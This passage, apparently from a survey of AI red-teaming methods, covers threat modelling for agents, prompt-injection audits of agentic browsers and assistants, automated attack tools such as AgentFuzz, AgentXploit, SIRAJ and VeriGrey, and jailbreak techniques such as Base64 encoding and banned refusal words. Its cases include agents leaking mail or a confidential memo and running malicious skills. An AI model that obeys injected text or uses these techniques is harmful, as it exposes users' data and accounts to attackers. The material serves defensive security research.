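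Access to the weights gave no visible advantage. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the black-box method succeeded in about 45% of attempts and the white-box method in about 24%. Choosing the characters at random worked about as well as choosing them with the weights. But this is more a comparison of two algorithms than of two levels of access, since an attacker who has the weights can also run the black-box method. Pasquini and colleagues argue that identifying an open model lets an attacker practise on a private copy, where no request limits apply and the target's owner can't see the attempts.

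Knowing exactly what the user would ask for made little difference either. The black-box method succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on Qwen3-4B when it tailored each injection to one task, and in 45.2% when it wrote injections for many tasks at once. On GPT-5, the strongest target, the figures were 4.5% and 4.7%. Knowing the general kind of work may matter more. Injections developed for office, banking and chat tasks were nearly as effective on travel tasks against Qwen3-4B, but never worked on travel tasks against GPT-5. Success rates on GPT-5 were already so low that this drop reflects only a small number of successful attacks.

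The white-box attacks worked much better on models from the same family than on others. Strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded in 22% to 36% of attempts on larger Qwen models, but in under 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at up to 7.7%. A fingerprint that identifies the right family but the wrong version could therefore still help an attacker choose which strings to try.

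Every attacker in the study knew the agent's tools and prompt templates, so the study can't show how much the rest of the checklist helps. The injections that worked on GPT-5 suggest that such knowledge is useful. Injections that posed as orders from an administrator mostly failed. The successful injections looked like content the agent expected to find, such as payment details in a bill, or presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task. To write one, an attacker has to know what the agent reads and what it can do.

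## Predicting weak points from components, data flows and trust boundaries

A red team can diagram what it knows about the target and look for places where an attacker's text could reach something valuable. Security engineers commonly use data flow diagrams, which show outside people and systems, running programs, stored data, and the flows of data between them. For the email assistant, the outside people are the user and anyone who can write to the user. The programs include the harness, the model and the filter. The stored data includes the mailbox, the company's documents and any notes the assistant keeps.

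In its guidance on threat modelling for AI, Microsoft advises teams to draw the system as it runs, because design documents often simplify it. It also recommends treating prompt assembly as a security boundary. The email assistant's harness might join the system prompt, the user's request, two emails and a saved note into one block of text. In a diagram, a single arrow labelled "prompt" would hide that several people wrote parts of that block, one of whom may be a stranger.

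The red team marks the trust boundaries and notes who can add text to each input. Wherever data crosses a boundary, the team asks what would fail if the model obeyed text it shouldn't.

| Input | Who can write to it | What fails if the model obeys it | What could prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Anyone | The assistant sends company documents to a stranger | The harness asks the user to approve outside mail |
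| Shared documents | Any employee | One employee obtains a colleague's private mail | The harness asks the user before forwarding mail |
| Saved notes | The model, after reading mail | An instruction in one email affects later conversations | The harness stops the model from saving text taken from mail |
| Chat window | The user | The user gets output that the developer forbids | The model's training and an output filter |

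Each row is nearly a vulnerability hypothesis. The enabling condition is that the protection in the last column is missing or incomplete, so the team checks that protection first. If the harness requires approval on every route for outgoing mail, the team can drop the first prediction without writing an attack.

The diagram doesn't show how often the model will obey, so the team has to assume that it sometimes will. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, recommends the stronger assumption that a model given untrusted input may produce any output, and that it may reveal any private information in its input.

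### Combining crossings into attack paths

Serious harm usually requires several crossings in a row. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), a report by a security company on web browsers with built-in AI agents, shows how to predict the harm from the combination. The diagram has four zones: the agent's conversation, the servers that run the model, the websites the user visits, and the rest of the internet. Every tool the agent has moves data between zones, and the testers predicted attacks from the movements that a browser's tools allowed:

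- If outside text can enter the conversation, an attacker can make the agent give false information.
- If the agent can also contact outside addresses, the attacker can steal the contents of the conversation.
- If the agent can also read websites where the user is logged in, the attacker can steal private data from those accounts.
- If outside text can enter and the agent can act on websites, the attacker can log the user into an account that the attacker controls.

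The testers carried out all four types of attack on real browsers. They didn't name the browsers because the vendors declined to coordinate on disclosure. The list also shows which change would block an attack. For example, an agent that works in a separate browser without the user's logins has no private accounts to read.

Routes out of a system are easy to overlook. The testers found they could leak data through an agent without unrestricted web access by hiding it in search queries or DNS lookups. A team that marked only the "send" tools as exits would have wrongly ruled out those attacks.

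A second audit shows the steps in order, from diagram to test. Perplexity, an AI search company, hired the same firm to test its Comet browser before launch. According to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), the testers drew two main zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers, and traced the paths that the assistant's tools created between them. They saw that a malicious web page might use those tools to take private data from the user's accounts. They then built five attacks, using techniques such as disguising instructions as a security check or a message from the user. Each attack sent the user's Gmail messages to the testers' server when the user asked for a summary of a page.

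One of the five attack messages contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the agent recognised the message as fraudulent and ignored it. Nobody could have predicted from a diagram that the attack depended on typos, but the prediction about the path was correct, because the other attacks used the same path with different wording.

The audit doesn't show how much the diagram helped, because no second team attacked Comet without it and the testers published no list of predictions that failed. *ThreMoLIA* (2025) cites other cases in which researchers used a threat model to attack applications built on language models, including one in an electricity grid. These are also reports of successes and have no comparison group.

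### STRIDE's six categories

A team can go through a diagram with a standard set of questions so that it doesn't depend only on its members' imagination. The best-known set is Microsoft's STRIDE, named after the initials of six types of threat:

- **Spoofing:** pretending to be another user or program
- **Tampering:** changing data or software without permission
- **Repudiation:** denying an action that nobody can prove
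- **Information disclosure:** obtaining private information
- **Denial of service:** making a system unavailable to its users
- **Elevation of privilege:** gaining access that the system should refuse

The kind of element determines which categories apply. For an outside person, the team considers spoofing and repudiation. For stored data or a data flow, it considers tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. For a running program, it considers all six categories. The team then works through a checklist of more specific threats in each category and discards those that don't fit its written assumptions about the system.

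STRIDE works well for much of the email assistant. A tester would ask whether a stranger can forge a manager's address, whether employees can alter documents they should only read, and whether the logs record which email caused the assistant to send a message. The question about logs comes from the repudiation category, which teams often forget.

Prompt injection fits these categories less neatly. A stranger can send a malicious email from their own address, and it can arrive unaltered by the normal route. Nothing goes wrong until the model treats the text as an instruction. A team could file the attack under elevation of privilege, because the stranger gets to use the assistant's permissions. But someone who has never heard of prompt injection is unlikely to think of it from that category.

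Embrace the Red's 2020 blog post *Threat modeling a machine learning system* applies Microsoft's threat-modelling software to Husky AI, a small system for recognising photographs of huskies. The software produced 96 possible threats from a diagram of the system, many of them repetitive. Most attacks specific to machine learning fitted a STRIDE category. The exception was altering a photograph until the model misclassified it, which the main text calls spoofing and the appendix lists under tampering. Neither category fits well, since the attacker impersonates nobody and changes only their own photograph before uploading it in the ordinary way. The blogger already knew about this attack, but a team that relied on the categories to suggest attacks might have missed it.

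The exercise was better at linking predictions to tests. Most threats in the appendix have a note on what a red team could try. For example, the blogger considered uploaded photographs safe from theft because the system held them only briefly in memory, but suggested checking whether copies ended up in a temporary folder. The blogger also ruled out an attack in which users corrupt the model by uploading mislabelled photographs, because Husky AI didn't learn from their uploads.

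### Starting from what an attacker can do to each asset

In *Threat Modeling for AI* (May 2025), Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel propose building the analysis around assets, meaning anything worth protecting, including training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs. For each asset, the team records what an attacker could do to it, such as read it, change it or only add to it. The team also breaks each known attack down into the minimum abilities it requires. If an attacker could have all of those abilities, the attack is a realistic threat to the target.

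The main example is a model that blocks offensive advertisements. An attacker puts a faint pattern on some harmless images that the developer will use for training. The model learns to treat the pattern as a sign that an image is acceptable, so the attacker can later get an offensive advertisement approved by adding the pattern to it. The attack works only if the attacker can both add training images and submit advertisements that contain the pattern. It fails, for instance, if the attacker can't afford the advertising space.

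The attacker only needs to add training data, not read or change anyone else's. A team that only asked whether outsiders could alter its dataset might answer no and overlook that the system collects new examples from the public. With the email assistant, a stranger likewise can't read or edit the user's mailbox but can add a message to it, which is enough for an indirect prompt injection.

The record of abilities doesn't depend on any particular attack, so when researchers publish a new attack, the team can compare its requirements with the record instead of studying the whole product again. The approach also covers parts the team can't inspect, such as a model from another company. The team writes down what an attacker might have done to that part before it arrived and gives reasons, such as the supplier's reputation or records of how the supplier made it.

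The results depend on the accuracy of both lists. If the team believes that an attack requires write access when adding data would be enough, it will wrongly dismiss the attack. It can also wrongly accept an attack, because the procedure pools the abilities from every part of the system. If only an employee can add training data and only an outsider would submit the advertisement, the team has to ask whether the two would work together. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues applied the method to a system that answers questions from company documents and concluded that attackers might get past its content filter. They don't report testing that prediction or measuring the method's accuracy.

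### Treating the model as a possible attacker

A red team can also suppose that the model itself is hostile and ask what it could do with its permissions. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security company NCC Group, recommends denying a model access to anything that an attacker shouldn't have, especially if the model reads untrusted data. A hostile email assistant could send documents to a competitor, delete mail, give the user false summaries or leave instructions in the saved notes. The team then checks which of these actions the harness would allow.

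In one NCC Group example, a model that compares financial records can read several customers' data at once, although the ordinary interface limits each customer to their own. The team can predict that a customer will be able to get other people's records through the model, because it has more access than the customer does. A tester can check this difference in access by comparing the model's permissions with the customer's.

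An application may leak data even if it hides the model's full output. Suppose it asks a model to rate jokes and shows the user only "funny" or "unfunny". An attacker who can inject instructions may be able to use the ratings as yes-or-no answers about the system prompt and recover it piece by piece. The team should therefore mark even a one-word reply as a route by which data can leave the system.

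The method also covers failures that don't involve an attacker. If a model can shut down a factory when it detects danger, the team should consider what happens if it never stops the machines or stops them constantly. In either case, checks that don't depend on the model can limit the damage.

The drawback is that the team makes the same predictions whether the model resists almost every injection or obeys them all. The method gives an upper limit on the damage but no estimate of how likely it is. It is therefore most useful for deciding what the harness must prevent. STRIDE prompts more questions about ordinary software faults and missing logs, and the asset-centred approach is better suited to training data and components from other companies. A team can apply all three to the same diagram.

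nccdavid favours white-box testing of AI systems, because the models respond slowly and inconsistently. For attacks that are hard to carry out outside a laboratory, interviewing the system's designers may be cheaper than trying the attack.

### Working backwards from harm

Microsoft's AI red team describes each attack or failure in five parts. Bullwinkel and colleagues apply the scheme to an assistant that summarises email:

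| Part | Meaning | Email example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | The email assistant |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A scammer |
| Tactics and techniques | The stages of the attack and the methods used | A prompt injection hidden in an email |
| Weakness | The fault that makes the attack possible | The model struggles to tell instructions from data |
| Impact | The resulting harm | The user follows a malicious link and installs malware |

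The actor doesn't have to be malicious. In one of the team's operations, testers played people in distress to see how a chatbot responded.

The team's first lesson is to start with impact, the last element in the scheme. Testers decide which harms could realistically occur, then work backwards to how someone could cause them. This requires understanding what the system can do and where people use it. For example, a small model that can't read encoded text is unlikely to follow an encoded instruction, so testing for that would probably waste time. A larger model may understand the encoding, so the test is more useful there. The setting matters because the same model poses a much greater risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write fiction.

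Microsoft similarly advises teams to start with assets and to decide which actions the system must never take. It includes users' safety and trust among the assets, so the team should also look for harm from people relying on wrong answers. The team can easily miss that harm when working from a data flow diagram, because every component may be working as designed when a user believes a false summary.

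### The outdated video component

In one of the Microsoft team's cases, an application that used generative AI to process videos relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video files. The old version made the application vulnerable to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to make requests on the attacker's behalf. Since the server is inside the owner's network, it may be able to reach systems that outsiders can't.

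The testers scanned the services the application used, created a malicious video file and uploaded it. They then checked the application's responses for details of internal resources. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, an attacker could have used the flaw to reach those resources and gain more privileges.

A team could predict this weakness from three facts on a good diagram: strangers can upload files, an FFmpeg version with a known flaw opens them, and FFmpeg can connect to the internal network. The vulnerability hypothesis would be that a malicious upload makes the server request an internal resource. A network rule blocking all such requests would be evidence against it. The owner changed the second and third facts by updating FFmpeg and moving it to an isolated environment with no access to network resources. The isolation should also limit the damage from the next flaw found in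 FFmpeg.

Testers who attacked only the model would have missed the problem, because the attack didn't depend on the model's output. A diagram without version numbers might not have helped either, since a box labelled "video processing" wouldn't show that the software had a known flaw. The published case shows that inspecting the architecture could have revealed the weakness, but it doesn't record whether the testers predicted it before they scanned the services.

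Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research on another weakness outside the model. An eavesdropper could reconstruct some encrypted chatbot replies from the lengths of the pieces they arrived in, and only a safer method of transmission could fix this.

### How many threats people find

Two useful measures of a team's predictions are precision, the share that are correct, and recall, the share of existing threats that the team predicted. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured both for STRIDE in a university course, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. Over three years, 57 master's students worked in teams to analyse a system for publishing digital newspapers. In the first two years, ten teams analysed a version without security controls, and two security experts then judged their lists of threats.

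The average team identified 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Precision averaged 0.81 and recall 0.36. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with login and access controls and did slightly worse, with precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.31.

Teams varied widely around these averages. One team found 53 threats and missed only 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more hours didn't reliably find more. In the first two years, each correct threat took an average of 33 minutes to identify, excluding write-up time. The students found the method fairly easy and seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

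Scandariato and colleagues found no particular threat that the student teams kept missing. They suspected that the number of possibilities had overwhelmed the students, since an exhaustive analysis would have produced 214 threats for the average diagram. If different teams miss different threats, combining the lists of people who worked separately should raise recall, though the study didn't test this.

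The experts counted a threat as correct if it matched an entry in STRIDE's catalogue, fitted the assumptions about the system and had a realistic description. Nobody attacked the system, so the precision of 0.81 doesn't show what share of attacks based on the predictions would work. Weissman, by contrast, expected at most a quarter of even his highest-priority hypotheses to survive a check of the code. The recall figure is also limited, because it covers only threats in a catalogue written long before language-model assistants existed.

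The participants were also students, and experienced testers might do better. Still, the students had more training in STRIDE than the two hours or less typical at Microsoft.

In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three newer methods designed with AI in mind to a real company's system, which used language models to read customers' emails and write market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's list of ten major risks for language-model applications, nine of which were relevant.

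The researchers identified threats in three of the nine categories with the STRIDE-based method, but missed prompt injection even though the system read email from outsiders. With each of the other two methods, they identified threats in four categories, including prompt injection. None of the methods led them to threats from suppliers' components or from giving a model too much freedom to act. The first gap matters for cases like the FFmpeg one, and the second for any assistant that can send mail.

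The comparison covered a single system and counted categories of risk, not actual vulnerabilities. Still, one of the seven company developers who reviewed the results wrote that, on its own, the team wouldn't have noticed the risk of data leaking through cloud services. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also cite research in which written descriptions of a system and its threats were sometimes more useful than the diagram for judging whether an analysis was complete. A red team should therefore keep written notes with its diagram.

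### Threat models written by language models

Language models can quickly produce long lists of threats, which might help with the low recall of human teams, but they can also invent threats. In *ThreatForest* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote attack trees (branching diagrams of the steps to an attacker's goal) for seven sample applications, and a panel of language models scored them. A judge from another model family agreed with the panel to within one grade on 97.6% of the graded judgements. The scoring was therefore consistent, but the judges may overlook the same things as the model that wrote the trees. The study didn't measure how often the model invented threats.

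A better test is to compare predictions with known flaws. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) does this with AzureGoat and VulnBank, two deliberately vulnerable applications. Evaluations more often use an expert's threat model as the answer key, so if a tool reports a real flaw that the expert missed, they count that report as an error. Testing against known flaws avoids that problem, but a team also needs to count wrong predictions, because otherwise a tool that lists every imaginable threat would get a perfect score.

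Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested eight language models on the narrower task of sorting six known threats to 5G mobile networks into STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently enough to be reliable, and extra training on security or telecommunications texts didn't consistently help. All eight were small, openly available models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. Sorting a threat that someone has already described is also a different task from finding one in a diagram.

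Recall is hard to measure on real products because nobody has a complete list of their flaws. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of software that audits AI agents automatically, checked the vulnerabilities it found in five agents but couldn't establish how many it had missed.

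## Finding attack paths automatically from code, descriptions and runtime traces

A team that draws a data flow diagram by hand can leave out a path because nobody knows it exists. Software can search for such paths in an agent's source code, in a description of its tools, or in a trace recorded while it ran. The code shows where data can go, the description shows what the agent can do, and the trace shows what the agent did in that run.

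### Tracing data through source code

The standard technique for code is taint analysis. The analysis tool marks any data that an attacker can influence as tainted where it enters the program (the source), then follows it to see whether it reaches a sensitive operation (the sink), such as running a command or changing a database. In an AI agent, the model's output also counts as a source, because an attacker who influences what the model reads may influence what it writes.

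Suppose the email assistant converts attachments by running a command that includes the attachment's file name. The stranger who sent the attachment chose that name. If the harness puts it into the command unchanged, the stranger may be able to add a second command.

*Agent Audit* (2026), a scanner for agents written in Python, searches for flaws like this in four steps. It marks the sources, then maps how values pass from one variable to another. Next, it looks for protective steps, such as a function that makes text safe to include in a command, and lowers the confidence it assigns to a finding if it detects one. Finally, it searches the map for a route from a source to a sink. It traces data within one function at a time, so it can miss a path that runs through several.

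Taint analysis can produce many false alarms. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, ran the scanner LLMSmith on 20 popular open-source agents. LLMSmith reports a flaw whenever it finds a chain of function calls from a user-facing entry point to a sink. Only 10 of its 342 reports were correct. In many of the others, users couldn't control the data that reached the sink, or the developers had added strict checks. LLMSmith had also linked functions that never call each other.

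It also missed 25 known flaws. Sixteen involved dangerous functions that weren't on its list of sinks. The other nine involved indirect calls, where the program chooses the function at runtime. Agents make many such calls because the model picks the tool.

### Searching backwards from dangerous operations

Liu and colleagues built AgentFuzz, a fuzzer that uses code analysis to choose targets and then attacks the running agent. A fuzzer runs a program on many varied inputs and keeps altering the most promising ones.

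AgentFuzz finds every place where the agent's code calls an operation from a fixed list of dangerous operations, then traces back through the functions that lead there. A language model reads the names of those functions and writes an ordinary request that should make the agent use them. AgentFuzz sends the request, records which functions ran and scores the request. The score rises if the functions that ran resemble the target operation in meaning or came close to it in the code, and falls each time AgentFuzz reuses the request. With the published weights, resemblance in meaning adds at most 5 points, and closeness in the code adds at most 0.5 until the request reaches the operation.

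AgentFuzz then alters the requests with the best scores. If the agent picked the wrong tool, a language model rewrites the request to describe the right one more clearly. If the agent picked the right tool but a condition in the code stopped the data, AgentFuzz calculates a value that satisfies the condition and puts it in the request. One agent needed both changes. Of its three search tools, only the one that checked permissions could run part of its input as code, and the input had to contain a particular label. An attacker had to get the model to choose that tool and copy the label into the tool's input.

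The 20 agents contained 828 calls to dangerous operations. AgentFuzz reported 34 flaws in 14 of the agents, and Liu and colleagues confirmed by hand that attackers could exploit all of them. Fourteen of the attacks also needed standard prompt-injection techniques, and five needed a way out of a sandbox, a restricted environment for running code. For each agent, the search took about three and a half hours of processor time and used an average of 690,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), costing no more than $6.90.

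AgentFuzz found 34 of 35 confirmed flaws, but this is weak evidence about what it missed, because nobody had a full list of the flaws. A random sample of 83 calls that it had classified as safe provides better evidence. Users couldn't control the data in 78 of them, strict checks protected another four, and the last one was exploitable. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws among all the calls it classified as safe, although one case is too few for a reliable estimate.

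AgentFuzz looks only for attacks that work with a single message, so it missed a flaw that required two, one to store the attacker's text and another to make the agent run it. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) targets flaws that span several tools. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* applies a similar search to attacks that exhaust an agent's resources and reports 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents.

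### Separating the search from the attack

*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two AI agents. One, the Analyzer, searches the target's code. It keeps a queue of things to investigate and writes its evidence in a report, so it doesn't have to hold everything in the model's input. For each candidate path, it records the entry point, the sensitive operation, the relevant lines of code and the conditions that must hold. These records are close to vulnerability hypotheses with enabling conditions, but they have no falsifiers.

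The Exploiter uses the records to attack a running copy of the target. It may read the code, but it can attack only through a channel open to a real attacker, such as an uploaded file. After a failed attempt, it studies the target's response and tries again. A separate program checks whether the harm occurred, so the Exploiter can't determine its own success.

Liang and colleagues tested the system on 72 publicly known flaws in 12 open-source projects, without telling it where the flaws were. They compared it with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the same model. The table gives averages over three runs. A direct path starts at an interface such as a chat window, and an indirect path starts in outside content that the agent reads later.

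| Test | Direct paths (59) | Indirect paths (13) | All (72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentXploit finds the path in the code | 74.6% | 59.0% | 71.8% |
| AgentXploit exploits a flaw after receiving a description of it | 91.5% | 71.8% | 88.0% |
| AgentXploit finds and exploits the flaw | 59.3% | 59.0% | 59.3% |
| Codex finds and exploits the flaw | 40.7% | 28.2% | 38.4% |
| Codex does so with AgentXploit's token limit | 48.0% | 38.5% | 46.3% |

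Finding the path was harder than exploiting it. In the first run, AgentXploit failed on 29 flaws, and in 20 of them the Analyzer had never reported the path. The hard part was often connecting two pieces of code that each looked harmless. In an old version of AutoGPT, one function let the model choose a web address to copy code from, then added the owner's username and access key to the request. An attacker who controlled the address would receive the key. Codex opened the file containing this function and moved on to another, while the Analyzer recorded the whole path.

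AgentXploit averaged 108,000 tokens and about seven and a half minutes per flaw, compared with 29,500 tokens and one minute for Codex. In 92 of 216 runs, Codex stopped early, declaring that it had finished without a successful attack. Raising its token limit and telling it to keep going narrowed the 21-percentage-point gap between the systems by 8 points. The written list of paths may explain some of the remaining 13 points, but the systems also had different prompts and ways of managing their work, and no experiment tested the list on its own.

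The results also don't show how much time a team would waste on false leads. Liang and colleagues checked every candidate path for only one project, OpenHands. Of its five candidates, two were valid flaws within the benchmark's scope, one was a real problem outside it and two were wrong. Across all the projects, the system also found eight vulnerabilities that weren't in the benchmark.

The 72 flaws were public, so the model's training data may have included information about some of them. When the researchers renamed functions, removed comments and moved files for 20 of the flaws, the share of paths found fell only from 71.7% to 68.3%. The Analyzer therefore wasn't relying much on familiar names, although it could still have relied on familiar code patterns.

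### Working from a description of the agent

Outsiders often can't see an agent's code but can get a list of its tools. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) starts from such a list and a set of broad risks, such as leaking private information. A language model turns each risk into six specific outcomes that the tools make possible, such as leaking a password. It then writes five test cases for each outcome. Each case contains the user's request, the content the agent will read and the sequence of tool calls that should lead to the harm. The model receives the cases it has already written for that outcome and must make the next one different.

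For 16 simulated agents with four risks each, this produced 1,920 test cases. Each set of 30 cases covered an average of 28.4 different sequences of tool calls, compared with 15.6 when the model wrote all 30 in one step without seeing earlier ones. A fixed benchmark of 429 cases averaged only 5.8, mostly because it was smaller. SIRAJ averaged 6.6 when it was also limited to 429 cases.

SIRAJ then uses a second model to turn each case into an attack, rewriting it up to three times with methods such as false urgency or an appeal to authority. Zhou and colleagues measured how often these attacks succeeded on cases that the agent had initially refused. With GPT-5-mini as the agent's model, the rate was 34% when the attacking model wrote each version independently, 38% when it saw its earlier versions, and 46% when it also saw what the agent had done in response. A small model trained for the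 task did about as well as a much larger one while writing about a third as many tokens.

These results come from simulated tools, so they can't show whether a real harness would have blocked the action. Some of the cases also may not count as attacks. In one, a user asks for help emailing their own social security number to a friend, and the agent fails the test if it complies. A red team may want to know about that behaviour, but it isn't a path from an attacker to a victim. In about half the cases, no attacker had planted anything in the content that the agent read.

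### Learning from what the agent does

Ordinary fuzzers keep an input if it makes the program run new code. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, argue that this works badly for agents, because much the same code runs whether the model decides to read a file or overwrite it. VeriGrey instead records the sequence of tools the agent calls. If an injection leads to a new tool or a new order of tools, VeriGrey keeps it and writes variations of it, even if the attack failed.

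A language model writes each variation from the attacker's goal, the user's likely task, the failed injection and the resulting tool calls. It has to present the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task. The injections that worked on GPT-5 in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* did the same.

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and team-chat tasks. The 97 user tasks had an average of 8.7 attacker goals each. For each user task, VeriGrey could run the agent up to 100 times and had to achieve every goal at least once. The baseline was their own version of the black-box fuzzer from *AgentFuzzer* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025), which later papers call AgentVigil.

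| Agent's model | Black-box baseline | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

The link to the user's task mattered more than the record of tool calls. On GPT-4.1, VeriGrey's success rate fell to 44.0% without the link and to 59.6% without the record. The record helped most with goals that took many steps, where removing it halved the success rate.

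In the AgentXploit experiments on AgentDojo, the Exploiter's success rate on GPT-4.1 fell from 79% to 69% when it could no longer see the target's responses and actions. In the SIRAJ tests, seeing the agent's actions added 5 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model. The three studies measured success differently, but in each the attacker did better with a record of what the agent had done.

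Zhang and colleagues also tested VeriGrey on two real agents. The first was Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, which VeriGrey attacked through a security-scanning tool under the attacker's control. VeriGrey achieved nine of its 10 goals, and the baseline achieved six. The second was OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can install add-ons called skills. Zhang and colleagues took 10 malicious skills from its public archive, only one of which made the agent do anything harmful in its original form. After VeriGrey rewrote them, between eight and ten worked, depending on the agent's model.

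### Commercial and open-source services on real applications

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested automated red-teaming services (Promptfoo, Dreadnode, PyRIT and DeepTeam) on 10 independently developed applications, including an email agent, a trading agent and a shop assistant. The results show how well widely available tools perform when the target has real permissions and workflows. The study did not test AgentFuzz, AgentXploit, SIRAJ or VeriGrey.

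The benchmark has 46 scenarios. In each, the service receives a goal and a form of access that a real attacker might have, such as the ability to post a product review. A separate program checks the application's records to see whether the harm occurred. Each service tried each scenario three times.

PyRIT, Dreadnode and Promptfoo each succeeded in 35 of 138 runs (25.4%), and DeepTeam succeeded in 29 (21.0%). All four together covered 18 scenarios, compared with 15 for the best single services, so using several added little. None of the four succeeded in any of the 14 scenarios involving the banking assistant, the home-automation agent or the agent that manages server clusters.

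These were small tests. A service could send at most ten messages in a direct attack and plant only one piece of text in an indirect one, whereas VeriGrey could run the agent 100 times for each user task. The average run took between one and just over two minutes and used 12,000 to 19,000 tokens. PyRIT used the fewest tokens, and its average run cost less than two cents. A larger budget might have produced more successes.

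### Why a reachable path may not be a working attack

A path is reachable if the code lets data travel from the attacker to the sensitive operation. For the attack to work, the model usually also has to act on that data as the attacker intends. Suppose code analysis shows that text from a stranger's email can reach an email assistant's send tool. The attack succeeds only if the assistant reads that email, the model calls the tool with the attacker's address and attaches a document useful to the attacker, and the harness accepts the request.

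If the assistant reads the email 90% of the time, calls the tool in 20% of those cases and gets the arguments right in half of those calls, the attack works 9% of the time, assuming the harness accepts every request. An attacker who sends 20 such emails has about an 85% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent.

In one GreyZone run, Promptfoo planted a note in an invoice to redirect a payment. The banking assistant selected the attacker as the recipient, chose a payment method, and then asked the user to confirm. The test ended there, with no money moved. The attack included nothing to get past the confirmation step, even though Promptfoo's instructions mentioned it. A real user might have noticed the wrong name or might have confirmed the payment.

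Models can also try to carry out an attack and fail. In VeriGrey's tests, Gemini CLI twice tried and failed to copy the user's private login keys, using a different command each time, before a later attempt worked. The one goal VeriGrey never achieved required the agent to install a missing program first, a step the attacker's instructions didn't mention.

On some reachable paths, the model's refusal is the only protection. Liu and colleagues found that agent developers often rely on the model where other programmers would write a check in code. For example, Microsoft's TaskWeaver instructed the model to reject risky requests.

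### Weaknesses that the code doesn't show

Code analysis looks for paths to operations that someone has listed as dangerous. It is much less useful when an attacker misuses an operation that the agent performs routinely.

One GreyZone application has an assistant called Morty, which serves a group chat, and a private agent called Meeseeks, which holds a confidential memo about a company takeover. Promptfoo, posing as an ordinary group member, requested the memo's contents from Morty, which refused several times. Promptfoo then claimed that the project lead had approved the request. Morty accepted this claim without checking it, got the memo's figures from Meeseeks and posted them to the group.

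No function malfunctioned. Someone reading the code could have seen that Morty can message Meeseeks and post to the group, and predicted that secrets might leak that way. But they couldn't have told from the code that the model would accept an unverified claim of approval. A single run of the attack might have missed this too, since Promptfoo failed in all three of its scored runs of this scenario but succeeded in another run that Zhou and colleagues describe in detail.

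The OpenClaw tests isolate the effect of wording more clearly because the agent's code was the same for the original and rewritten skills. In one case, VeriGrey made the agent install a malicious package by describing the installation as "Step 1" instead of listing the package as a requirement. In another, it added a sentence saying that the tool needed no manual intervention. The agent recognised the skill as a likely attack but ran the commands anyway.

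## Predicting weak points from training and observed behaviour

A red team could not have predicted from a diagram or code scan which wording would work in the OpenClaw tests. To make such predictions, the team needs some idea of how the model will respond to different inputs. It can reason from how developers train models, look up how similar models behaved in experiments, or send the target a small set of inputs and study the replies.

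### Two explanations for jailbreaks

Developers first train a chatbot to predict text from a huge collection, then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two ways in which this training leaves a model open to jailbreaks.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (Wei et al., 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails. The first is "competing objectives". Safety training rewards the model for refusing, while the rest of its training rewards it for following instructions and continuing text in a likely way. An attacker can write a request that sets these goals against each other. The second is "mismatched generalization". The model learns its general abilities from far more varied text than its safety training contains, so it can understand some kinds of request that nobody has trained it to refuse.

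The researchers then used these hypotheses to design attacks. To exploit competing objectives, they told the model to open its answer with an agreeable phrase. The model tends to follow this instruction because it looks harmless, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such an opening. Another attack banned the words models usually use to refuse. To exploit mismatched generalization, they wrote requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. A large model had probably learned to read Base64 from the internet, but its safety training was unlikely to include any.

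Wei and colleagues tried 30 attacks on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, and labelled the answers by hand. The strongest attack, which combined several techniques, succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. On 317 further requests they hadn't looked at while designing the attacks, it succeeded on 93% with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

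Comparisons between versions of an attack are better evidence about the hypotheses. On GPT-4, the agreeable opening worked on 22% of requests, but only 6% when the researchers replaced it with "Hello!". Banning the language of refusal worked on 25% of requests, and reversing those rules worked on none. Base64 worked on 34% of requests with GPT-4 and 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't read it. A popular role-play attack worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play, though other attacks still worked on Claude.

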